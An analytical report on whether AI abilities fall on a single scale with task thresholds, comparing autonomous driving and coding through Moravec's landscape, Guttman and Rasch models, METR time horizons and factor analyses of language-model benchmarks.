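# Does each task need a minimum level of general intelligence? The single-scale assumption, autonomous driving and coding

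## The assumption and the terms it uses

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are based on the assumption that intelligence is a quantity, and that a system can do any given human task once it has enough of it. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 because they had repeatedly entered closed construction zones. It also notes that Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Leading AI laboratories say that AI models were writing much of their code that year.

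Most adults learn to drive and few learn to program for a living, so anyone who ranks tasks by how many people master them would have expected AI to handle driving before programming. Whether the actual order counts against the single-scale assumption depends on what the assumption is. It combines three claims, and people who argue about it often accept one and dispute another.

The one-scale claim is that the abilities of AI systems can be ranked on a single scale from less to more intelligent. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model of intelligence and argue against it. They point out that the model concerns ranking, not the pace of progress, so someone who predicts an exponential "intelligence explosion" still needs a single quantity to plot on the vertical axis. The threshold claim is that each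 task has a minimum level on that scale, below which systems fail and above which they succeed. The transfer claim is that success or failure at one task therefore shows what a system can do at others.

A person can accept the one-scale claim and reject the threshold claim. Suppose three systems score 30, 50 and 80 on an agreed scale of intelligence, and succeed on 60%, 75% and 90% of attempts at any given task. The scale ranks them correctly on every task, but there is no score at which failure turns into success. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group, describes curves of this sort, on which performance at a task rises with intelligence. Its example is looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find the fact about ten times faster, but there is no particular speed at which searching becomes possible.

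One can just as easily accept thresholds and reject transfer. Suppose that writing software takes a score of 40 and driving takes 70, but nobody has measured either number. A system at 50 writes good software. An observer learns that the system has passed the minimum for software but learns nothing about whether it can drive. To infer that, the observer also has to know which minimum is higher, and people tend to guess this from their own sense of what is hard. So the freeway ban and the AI-written code don't refute a single scale on their own, because its defender can place driving above coding.

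### Where the picture comes from

The best-known image of the assumption is the "landscape of human competence" that Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, describes in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Arithmetic and rote memorization lie in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. "Advancing computer performance is like water slowly flooding the landscape," he writes. The water had driven out human calculators and record clerks half a century earlier. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

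A flood has one surface and covers each place when it reaches that place's height, so the image contains both the one-scale claim and the threshold claim. The physicist Max Tegmark made this explicit when he redrew the landscape for his book *Life 3.0* (2017). His caption, reproduced on the web page *AI: The Great Flood*, equates height with difficulty for computers and sea level with what computers can do. Moravec used height slightly differently, to represent how good humans are at a task. He thought humans were strongest in areas that had long mattered for survival. The idea that computers will take over tasks in order of these heights is a further hypothesis, close to what people now call Moravec's paradox. Moravec put neither driving nor programming on his map. But driving relies on perception and quick physical coordination, and programming looks more like theorem proving, so a reader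 in 1998 could have used the landscape to guess that computers would master programming before driving.

To predict when computers would match human performance, Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He started with the retina, which he estimated performs about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. Because the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, he estimated that matching all of human performance would take roughly 100 million MIPS. He predicted that home computers would reach that level before 2030.

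Moravec also listed what machine vision had managed at each level of computing power. One MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 10,000 MIPS to find three-dimensional objects in clutter. This is the most literal form of the threshold claim, with computing power used as the measure of intelligence. But he also wrote that there are "considerations other than sheer scale", since the best programs at 1 MIPS were hand-crafted while the larger ones increasingly learned from examples. And he rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS for chess and about a thousand for anything else, which puts it at two different levels on the same scale.

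A second picture, a horizontal line, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he wrote that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from "village idiot" to Einstein. He redrew it with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and the line continuing far to the right. He reasoned that the two humans have the same brain parts and differ by "engine tweaks", while the design of a chimpanzee's brain is much further from theirs.

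Yudkowsky used the line to stop his audience from treating the cleverest human as the upper limit of intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, looked at the diagram in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky admitted that his own idea of what lies to the right came from science fiction, and that reasoning from it was a fallacy. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, already refused to accept "intelligence as a scalar value". The line shows how far apart minds are but has no tasks on it, so nobody could use it to tell when a machine will be able to drive.

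*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) observes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom followed Yudkowsky on this point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom turned the line into a sequence of events in which AI does not stop at the human level. AI starts at zero and reaches the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, then that of a chimpanzee after many more years, and that of the village idiot after many more again. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten," a leading theoretical physicist.

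Bostrom supported this by comparing Witten with Kanzi, an ape that had mastered 200 lexical tokens. Only about 250,000 generations separate each of them from their common ancestor, which he considered too few for complicated new brain machinery to evolve. He inferred that relatively minor changes must explain how we went from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles, and that further changes to whatever does the thinking could matter as much. He wanted his audience to conclude that the time between human-level AI and something far beyond it may be short, and that work on controlling such systems should come first. He also moved slightly from ranking minds towards ranking tasks when he described mouse-level AI as something that can navigate cluttered environments as well as a mouse can.

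Other writers made the line look more like a measurement than it was. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) gives rats a score of 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200, but warns in capital letters that IQ does not work this way. It uses the numbers to explain how fast AI might pass through the human range.

The argument about risk perhaps doesn't depend much on intelligence being a single scale. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* defends the single scale as a simplification and grants that intelligence has many facets. On that view, it is enough that overall capability keeps rising until nobody can find anything important at which AI is worse than people. This reply is reasonable for the argument about risk, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know when cars will drive themselves. That person needs to know where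 driving falls while AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others.

### Tasks, reliability and the vocabulary of driving and coding

In this report, a task is a kind of job together with the conditions for doing it and a standard for success. Everyday words for tasks, such as "driving", usually leave out the conditions and the standard. When Moravec wrote that 100-MIPS machines could follow roads, he was referring to the long trips of Navlab, a Carnegie Mellon test vehicle whose mental power he compared to a housefly's. Keeping a vehicle on the road and taking strangers across a city at night are both driving, but there is no reason to expect them to require the same minimum level of general intelligence.

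Capability is whether a system can do a task on at least some attempts in decent conditions. Reliability is the share of attempts, miles or hours that pass without a failure. A demonstration video is evidence of capability but very weak evidence of reliability. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to classify progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It rates a system separately on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with skilled adults, and generality, which is the range of tasks where it performs that well. By this standard, a language model that can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct falls short on performance, however broad it is. The paper also proposes crediting a system with what it has shown it can do even if nobody uses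 it, because legal and social obstacles can hold back a capable system. A ban can therefore be evidence about reliability only through the reasons the regulator gives for it.

Reliability is usually an average, which can hide poor performance in rare situations. Average-case performance weights each situation by how often it comes up, while worst-case performance is how the system does in the situation it handles worst. Suppose a car's only weakness is a kind of roadwork that makes up one mile in ten thousand, and it makes a serious mistake on half of those miles. It averages one serious mistake in 20,000 miles, but for a road worker on one of the roadwork miles, the chance of a serious mistake is one in two. Waymo's crash figures are averages over all the miles its cars drive with passengers and no driver, whereas the California order concerned particular situations on freeways, so both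 can be right.

Driver assistance and a robotaxi differ in who is responsible for the driving, which is how SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts vehicles into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed for long stretches and a Level 2 system handles both, but the person remains the driver and has to watch the road the whole time. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is on. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. If something goes wrong at Level 4, the system has to get itself to a safe state without help from anyone in the car. A Level 4 system drives only within stated conditions, while a Level 5 system would drive anywhere a person could. A robotaxi is at Level 4 because it carries passengers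 with nobody in the driver's seat responsible for driving.

These levels do not rank skill. A slow shuttle on one fixed route can be at Level 4, while a car that handles most roads under its driver's supervision is at Level 2. Morris and colleagues modeled their levels of AGI on the SAE levels, but theirs do rank ability. After the freeway ban, Waymo stopped selling driverless freeway rides but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. A specialist can step in, so a mistake by the software is less likely to cause an accident.

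The conditions attached to Level 4 are called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds and weather in which the makers intend an automated driving system to work. Official permission is a separate limit. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports that in November 2025 California extended Waymo's permit from a few areas, including San Jose and the San Francisco Peninsula, to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, but that the company gave no date for starting service in the new areas. Any figure for a robotaxi's reliability applies to the places and conditions where it was driving at the time, so an operator can change the figure without changing the software, for example by giving up freeways or starting to drive in snow.

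In remote assistance, people at a distance advise a driverless car when its software can't resolve a situation with confidence. For instance, they might look through its cameras and confirm that a lane is closed. The software still does the driving. A fleet's record therefore depends partly on these helpers, so it isn't a pure measure of what the software can do alone.

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and tests code over many steps with little human input. It differs from a tool that suggests a programmer's next line roughly as a robotaxi differs from driver assistance. However, a programmer can often review an agent's work before anyone relies on it, while a passenger can't review a robotaxi's driving beforehand.

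Much of the evidence about coding agents comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on equal terms. The usual score is the share of tasks a system gets right, so it is an average over the tasks the designers chose. Morris and colleagues warn that benchmarks that are easy to automate may miss the skills people value, and they ask for tasks closer to real work. For a coding agent, one such task would be changing a large program that other people have to maintain, where passing the tests is only part of doing the job well.

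## Three exact forms of the assumption

The strictest form of the assumption is a Guttman scale, which the social scientist Louis Guttman described in 1944 for analyzing questionnaires. Applied to AI, it orders all tasks from easiest to hardest and gives each system a level in that order. The system passes every task below its level and fails every task above it.

### The sharp form

Three tasks have eight possible records of passes and failures, but a Guttman scale allows only four: no passes, the easiest task only, the two easiest, or all three. The number of tasks a system passed therefore determines which ones it passed. Three kinds of existing software are enough to test this.

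| | Play chess | Drive across town | Fix a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Robotaxi software | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Coding agent | Depends on the standard | Fail | Pass |

Whether a coding agent can play chess depends on how strong its opponent is and whether it may install a chess engine, but the other two rows are enough to test the sharp form. If chess is easier than driving, the driving software should also be able to play chess, and if driving is easier, the chess engine should be able to drive. Neither can. This is a reversal, in which each of two systems succeeds at a task the other fails. A single reversal refutes the sharp form, because no order of the two tasks fits both systems.

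Researchers who use Guttman scales on people usually tolerate some errors. They calculate a coefficient of reproducibility, which is one minus the share of responses that are errors. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, by Douglas Coleman of the University of Toledo, gives 0.90 as the conventional minimum. The table has nine cells. If the coding agent fails at chess, at least two cells must change for the table to fit a Guttman scale, so the coefficient is 0.78. If it passes, one cell must change and the coefficient is 0.89. Both are below the minimum, but three systems picked for their differences can't show how often reversals occur.

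A defender can reply that the scale applies only to general-purpose systems, such as the language models inside coding agents. Engineers built the chess engine and the robotaxi software for one job each, so it's unsurprising that they fail at other tasks. This reply is fair, but it means the defender can no longer cite Deep Blue's victory as evidence that AI had reached the level chess requires. Nor can they use robotaxis' successes or mistakes to judge whether AI has reached the level driving requires. They also have to accept that a system can drive without much general intelligence, so the minimum level applies only to systems that learn to drive by general means. And they have to define "general-purpose" in advance, because otherwise they can dismiss any system that breaks the order as too narrow.

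### Thresholds in economic models

Forecasters and economists use sharp thresholds to convert one rising quantity into the share of work that machines can do. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used effective training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training an AI model, adjusted upwards as algorithms improve. In his model, AI can do a cognitive task once training compute passes the requirement for that task, provided there is also enough computing power to run the system. His central assumption was that, with the algorithms of 2020, a system would need 10^36 operations to do all cognitive tasks and 10^32 to do the first 20%, weighted by economic value. If the requirements for the remaining tasks were spread evenly between those two figures on a logarithmic scale, 10^34 operations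 would be enough for 60% of tasks.

Davidson's model depends on how large each share of tasks is but not on which tasks are in it, so it doesn't predict whether AI will be able to drive before it can program. A reversal between a chess engine and a robotaxi is only weak evidence against the model. The evidence would be stronger if training compute grew a hundredfold and the share of tasks AI could do barely changed, or if small specialized systems kept doing valuable tasks that the largest models couldn't.

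Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh made the order of tasks more explicit in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They divided work into small tasks ranked by complexity, with a cutoff that rises as technology improves. Machines can do every task up to the cutoff, and people have to do the rest. Wages then depend largely on the most complex tasks. If there is a maximum complexity, the cutoff eventually reaches it and wages collapse. If complexity has no upper limit and enough of the work is very complex, some tasks always remain for people and wages may rise forever.

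Under this model, a machine cannot take over one task while a less complex task remains out of reach. To test this, researchers would need to measure complexity independently of what machines can already do. If they inferred complexity from the order in which AI masters tasks, no order could contradict the model.

### The probabilistic form

A coding agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next, which a sharp threshold can't represent. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each attempt a probability of success instead. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, present it as the simplest model in item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many educational tests:

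P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. The model defines a task's difficulty as the ability at which P is 50%. A system one unit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a system three units above it succeeds 95% of the time. So "the minimum level for driving" is undefined until someone chooses a success rate.

In this model, the more able system is still more likely to succeed on every task, and the same tasks are harder for every system. If one system's ability is one unit higher than another's, its odds of success are 2.72 times as high on every task. The Guttman scale is an extreme case of this model, because multiplying the difference between ability and difficulty by larger and larger numbers makes the curve steeper until it approaches a step.

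Under the Rasch model, a reversal on single attempts no longer refutes the single-scale assumption. If two systems with abilities 1 and 0 each make one attempt at two tasks with difficulties 0 and 1, the model gives about a 10% chance that each system will succeed only at the task the other fails, even though one system is better at both. A reversal counts against the model only if it persists in the success rates over many attempts.

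In practice, success rates rise faster with ability on some tasks than on others. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each task a slope:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose driving across town has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 0.5, and fixing a bug has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Ability | Driving across town | Fixing a bug |
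|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 62% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 82% | 98% |

The curves cross at an ability of about 1.33. Fixing the bug is the harder task below that point, and driving is harder above it. An observer who had seen only weak systems would expect AI to master driving first. The order also depends on the success rate people demand. Driving reaches 50% at a lower ability than bug fixing does, but it needs an ability of 4.4 to reach 90%, while bug fixing needs 2.1. So even if a single ability determines every result, neither task may consistently require more of it.

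Curves like these occur in real tests. *Construct Problems with Descriptive IRT* (Wright and Bock, 1996) gives the example of "tontine" and "incredulity", two words from a spelling test. People of middling ability found them equally easy, but weak spellers found "tontine" easier than "incredulity" and strong spellers found it harder.

There is a small example from software too. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gave three language models some outstanding issues from its own code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports the scores, from 0 to 1, that the code's maintainers gave the results. On one issue, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.35 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.45. On another, GPT-4o averaged 0 and Claude 1, so the second issue was harder than the first for GPT-4o but easier for Claude. OpenAI's o1 beat Claude on the first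 issue, 0.875 to 0.45, but did slightly worse on the second, 0.85 to 1. The two-parameter model allows two issues to swap order of difficulty between systems. It doesn't allow two systems to swap rank between issues, because with positive slopes the more able system has the better chance on every task. But each system made only five or six attempts at each issue, so chance could account for the swap between o1 and Claude.

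Specialists disagree about what to do when curves cross. *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory* (Stemler and Naples, 2021) connects the dispute to whether two students with the same test score know the same amount. Followers of Rasch would rather change the test than accept crossing curves, and Wright and Bock conclude that a model with crossing curves does not measure anything. A test designer can remove "tontine" from the test, but someone forecasting when cars will drive themselves can't remove driving, because it is the task they want to predict.

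Zhou and colleagues add two more numbers for each question: the chance of guessing correctly and the highest chance of success any system can have. Applied to 12 language models and 41,871 benchmark questions, their method predicted 80.0% of outcomes correctly. An extension of the one-parameter model managed 79.7%, so the extra numbers added very little accuracy. Both methods assume that each language model has a single ability, so their accuracy doesn't show that one ability is enough. To test that, researchers would have to compare them with a method that allows several.

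### METR's form: difficulty as human time

The models above estimate difficulty from the systems' own results. METR instead sets the difficulty of most tasks beforehand, by timing skilled people. Its formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log2 horizon − log2 task length)))

The log2 of a number rises by one each time the number doubles. Task length is the time a person takes to do the task, and the horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. With a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, a system succeeds on 65% of half-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

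This version is easier to test than the Rasch model. Someone using the Rasch model can call a task difficult because systems fail it, while METR has to use the measured human times. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithm of human time and AI models' average failure rate. For the software and research tasks studied, this strongly supports ranking tasks by human time.

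To fit the slope, METR has each system attempt about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Any pair of values for the horizon and the slope gives a probability of success on each task. METR chooses the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most likely. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, this means maximizing the sum, over all tasks, of

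w × (S × log P + (1 − S) × log(1 − P))

where S is the share of attempts the system passed and w is a weight. If a task belongs to a family of n similar tasks, its weight is 1/√n. Sixteen variations on one puzzle therefore count as much as four unrelated tasks.

Failures on very easy tasks have a large effect on this sum. If a curve gives a system a 99.9% chance of success and the system fails, log(1 − P) is a large negative number, so the best fit becomes a flatter curve. METR showed this by altering the record of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time almost doubled, to more than two hours. Comparing two systems by their 50% horizons alone can therefore be misleading.

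In METR's formula the slope belongs to the system, whereas in the two-parameter model it belongs to the task, so under METR's formula the curves of two systems can cross. *Crossing Person Response Functions* describes the same effect in human tests, where people's ranking changes on either side of the crossing point. Suppose system A has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.4, and system B has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1. On tasks of seven and a half minutes, B succeeds 95% of the time and A 83%. On eight-hour tasks, A succeeds 31% of the time and B 5%. Neither system is more capable at every task length, so METR's formula does not guarantee the one-scale claim.

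However, there is little sign in the data that systems differ in this way. METR tested several versions of the formula by leaving out a family of tasks and predicting the results on it. The version with one slope for all systems predicted best. With a shared slope, the curves can't cross, and the formula becomes a Rasch model in which human time sets the difficulty. The test result supports the one-scale claim for METR's tasks, which are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

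The formula fits worst where it implies that a system should do equally well on any two tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third. If its chance of passing each task had been 50%, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. So individual tasks may have fairly sharp thresholds for a given system, but human time is a poor guide to where they are. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues found that the models' successes still had an average correlation of 0.40 with each other after accounting for task length, so the models tend to find the same tasks unexpectedly easy or hard.

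*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty and found that they varied widely. A sizable share of tasks were as hard for AI as tasks that take people 22 times as long. The author concluded that the task lengths METR reported for 80% success were about ten times too long. People who work with METR replied that its curves already reflect much of the variation, because they pool all attempts at tasks of a given length. One of them, a statistician, had built a similar model and got task lengths about twice as long as METR's. The size of the error is therefore unclear, but both sides accept that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

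Even the length of a task depends on who does it. One issue in METR's own code, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and an outside contractor about an hour and a half. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes, so at a slope of 0.6 the formula predicts a success rate of 86% from the maintainer's time and 32% from the contractor's. o1 failed all eight attempts, which would happen about one time in 20 if its success rate were 32%. The contractor's time was therefore the better predictor, though still not a very good one.

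METR has also applied the formula to other organizations' benchmarks, but it excluded some from its main analysis because task length predicted difficulty too weakly. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that the slope on METR's own tasks is usually about 0.6, which means that the odds of failure rise 1.8-fold each time a task doubles in length. METR excludes a benchmark if the slope is below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At 0.25, the odds of failure rise only 1.28-fold per doubling, and a task would have to be about 47 times shorter for success to rise from 50% to 80%, compared with five times shorter at 0.6. When the curve is very flat, a small change in the scores changes the horizon a lot, and the horizon often lies far beyond the longest task tested.

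Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, shows the problem. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If accuracy kept falling at that rate, it would stay above 50% until the videos were over 1,000 minutes long. METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't take many more steps to answer than one about a short video. Video length is also a poor measure of how long a person would need to answer, since a person can skip through a long video.

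METR is right to exclude such benchmarks when it wants a meaningful horizon. But they are evidence against the claim that length determines difficulty, at least when length means the length of a video. Researchers who looked only at the benchmarks that pass the cutoff would find that length predicts difficulty partly because they had removed the cases where it doesn't.

Human time can't put driving and programming on the same scale either. A drive across town might take a person 20 minutes, and many bugs take longer than that to fix. If one horizon covered both, a coding agent that could fix those bugs would be even better at driving. METR instead expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so a system's software horizon alone doesn't show whether it can drive.

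## Whether the abilities of AI systems lie on one scale

If the abilities of AI systems lie on one scale, a system that beats another on one kind of test should usually beat it on other kinds too. Researchers look for this pattern with factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. They give many systems the same set of tests, calculate how strongly each pair of tests correlates, and look for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that could produce those correlations. The simplest version has only one:

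score on a test = loading × general factor + everything else

Scores and the factor are both measured in standard deviations from the average. The loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and "everything else" covers luck and any skill that only this test needs. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and have only the factor in common, they correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Squaring a loading gives the share of the test's variance (the spread of the systems' scores) that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for the first test and 64% for the second.

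### What factor analyses have found

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 language models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They analyzed these models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and factual knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, while human intelligence tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. A single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

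That figure comes from a model with more than one factor. When Ilić and Gignac tried a model with a single factor, it scored 0.814 on a fit index, below their minimum of 0.95. To get an acceptable fit, they added a second factor for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of very similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. So a large general factor can exist even when one factor is not enough to explain the scores.

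Some of the difference between language models and people probably comes from the tests. Many had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of luck on the scores. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. All 12 tests were in text, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac expect general intelligence to show up on both verbal and spatial tests, so they avoided calling their factor "artificial general intelligence".

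Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even stronger factor in 156 models. It accounted for 75% of the variance on ten widely used benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They chose one factor using parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those in random data. But the same method had pointed to one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, where a single factor fit badly. The result from the 156 models is good evidence that one factor dominates and weaker evidence that the others don't matter.

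*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) directly compared six structures by fitting them to the answers that more than 4,000 models gave on six benchmarks. The table lists four of the six, which are enough to show the pattern. The last column gives the chance that a structure, tested on answers not used to fit it, assigned a higher probability of being right to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one.

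| Structure | Misfit to the correlations (lower is better) | Telling right answers from wrong (50% is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 95% |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 90% |
| A general factor plus one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 95% |
| The same, with the benchmark factors free to correlate | 0.04 | 77% |

Unrelated factors fit the correlations worst, so the benchmarks have something in common. A single general factor fits much better, and its misfit of 0.06 is good by the usual conventions, but it predicts individual answers less accurately than a general factor combined with benchmark factors. The most flexible structure has the lowest misfit but predicts new answers poorly, which suggests that it has fitted noise.

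Hardy and colleagues conclude that the general factor is real and stable but that one dimension alone is untenable. Their evidence for the general factor is stronger than their evidence against a single dimension. When they shuffled the questions at random between benchmarks, the flexible factor structures could still fit well, so some of what the benchmark factors measure may have little to do with the skills the benchmarks are named after.

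One of the extra factors, instruction following, looks like a separate skill. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, but size made almost no difference to how well a model followed instructions once the general factor was accounted for. Training on instructions made a large difference. That training was also associated with lower scores on the "soft reasoning" factor, although this effect was much less stable. If that effect holds up, developers can raise one ability while lowering another, and a single number can't represent both changes.

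The result also depends on how researchers express the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of text puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm and evaluating logical formulas. With ordinary percentages, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors jointly explained. After Kearns corrected the percentages for guessing, converted them into log odds and added the size of each model to the analysis, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

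Kearns attributes this change mostly to model size. However, another analysis in the thesis used log odds without model size, and its largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion to log odds is the more likely cause. In percentages, the step from 50% to 60% is the same size as the step from 89% to 99%. In log odds, the second step is about six times as big, so differences between the strongest systems count for much more. The Rasch model also uses log odds, so anyone who accepts it as the right way to measure ability can't dismiss the conversion as a trick.

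Even so, the thesis does not rule out a general factor. Its method allows factors to correlate, and the two largest both rise with model size, so something more general may underlie both. An alternative method that attributes at least 73% of the variance to one component predicted scores on left-out puzzles about as well, and the difference was not statistically significant.

An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors. Kearns suspects that one of them, comprehension, mostly reflects model size. The number of factors varies with the models, the tests and the method. But in all these studies, scores on text benchmarks largely rise and fall together, which supports a loose version of the one-scale claim for language models.

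### What a general factor does not show

A strong correlation still leaves room for many exceptions. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.73, the average in Ilić and Gignac's study, and the scores follow a bell curve. For two systems picked at random, there is about a 24% chance that the one that scores higher on the first test scores lower on the second. Even at 0.95, the chance is about 10%. Such a swap is a reversal if the pass mark on each test lies between the two systems' scores.

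A correlation does not depend on how high the scores are. Three systems that score 60, 70 and 80 on a programming test might score 6, 7 and 8 on a driving test. The correlation would be a perfect 1, yet none of them could drive. Factor analysis can therefore show that two tasks draw on a common ability, but not how much of it either task requires. To support the threshold claim, researchers would have to find the level at which systems begin to succeed and check that those below it fail.

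The size of a general factor also depends on which systems are in the sample. Among children aged four to fourteen, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. In a class of ten-year-olds, the correlation largely disappears. Model size has a similar but weaker effect on language models. In Kearns's data, the average correlation between puzzles was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after subtracting the scores predicted from each model's size. The systems in these studies are also closely related. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the leaderboard they used are modified, merged or compressed versions of a small number of models.

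None of the studies included chess engines or robotaxi software. If a researcher added them, their scores on text benchmarks would be close to zero or meaningless, but they would far outscore language models at chess or driving. The correlations between chess or driving and the other tasks would drop, and some might become negative. Because the studies left out such systems, the general factor describes only language models.

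The choice of tests matters just as much. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests designed for people and gave them to ten AI models that accept images. In one of them, Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker works out which pattern completes a grid. Scores on the image version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. This estimate is very rough because it is based on at most ten models, and even with all ten, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. But the three tests combined had a correlation of 0.86 with the same average, so the general factor extended to most of what the tests measured.

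In a second test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.989 when it also got the same information in words, so it could do the reasoning but had trouble doing it from pictures alone. Whether the information came as pictures or text made no significant difference to the scores of the 11 people who took the test. This matters for driving, where the input is mostly visual, though a box puzzle is very different from driving in traffic.

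### Different kinds of work

In July 2025, METR used nine existing benchmarks to compare AI progress across kinds of work. The results cover models available in the first half of that year, but they show how far apart the abilities of AI systems can be at a given time.

| Kind of work | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
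| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driver assistance | Not comparable | About 20 months |

The computer tasks involve clicking through programs and websites much as an office worker would. If horizons double every four months, closing a 40- to 100-fold gap takes 21 to 27 months, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. A single ability could explain this lag if computer tasks are harder for AI than software tasks of the same length, by an amount that stays the same as models improve.

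The gap may have a cause other than a lack of general intelligence, though. The paper introducing OSWorld, a benchmark in which models work from images of the screen, attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which can happen even when a model knows which button to press. Inaccurate clicking is probably only part of the explanation, because models also did badly on WebArena, a benchmark that gives them web pages as code. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

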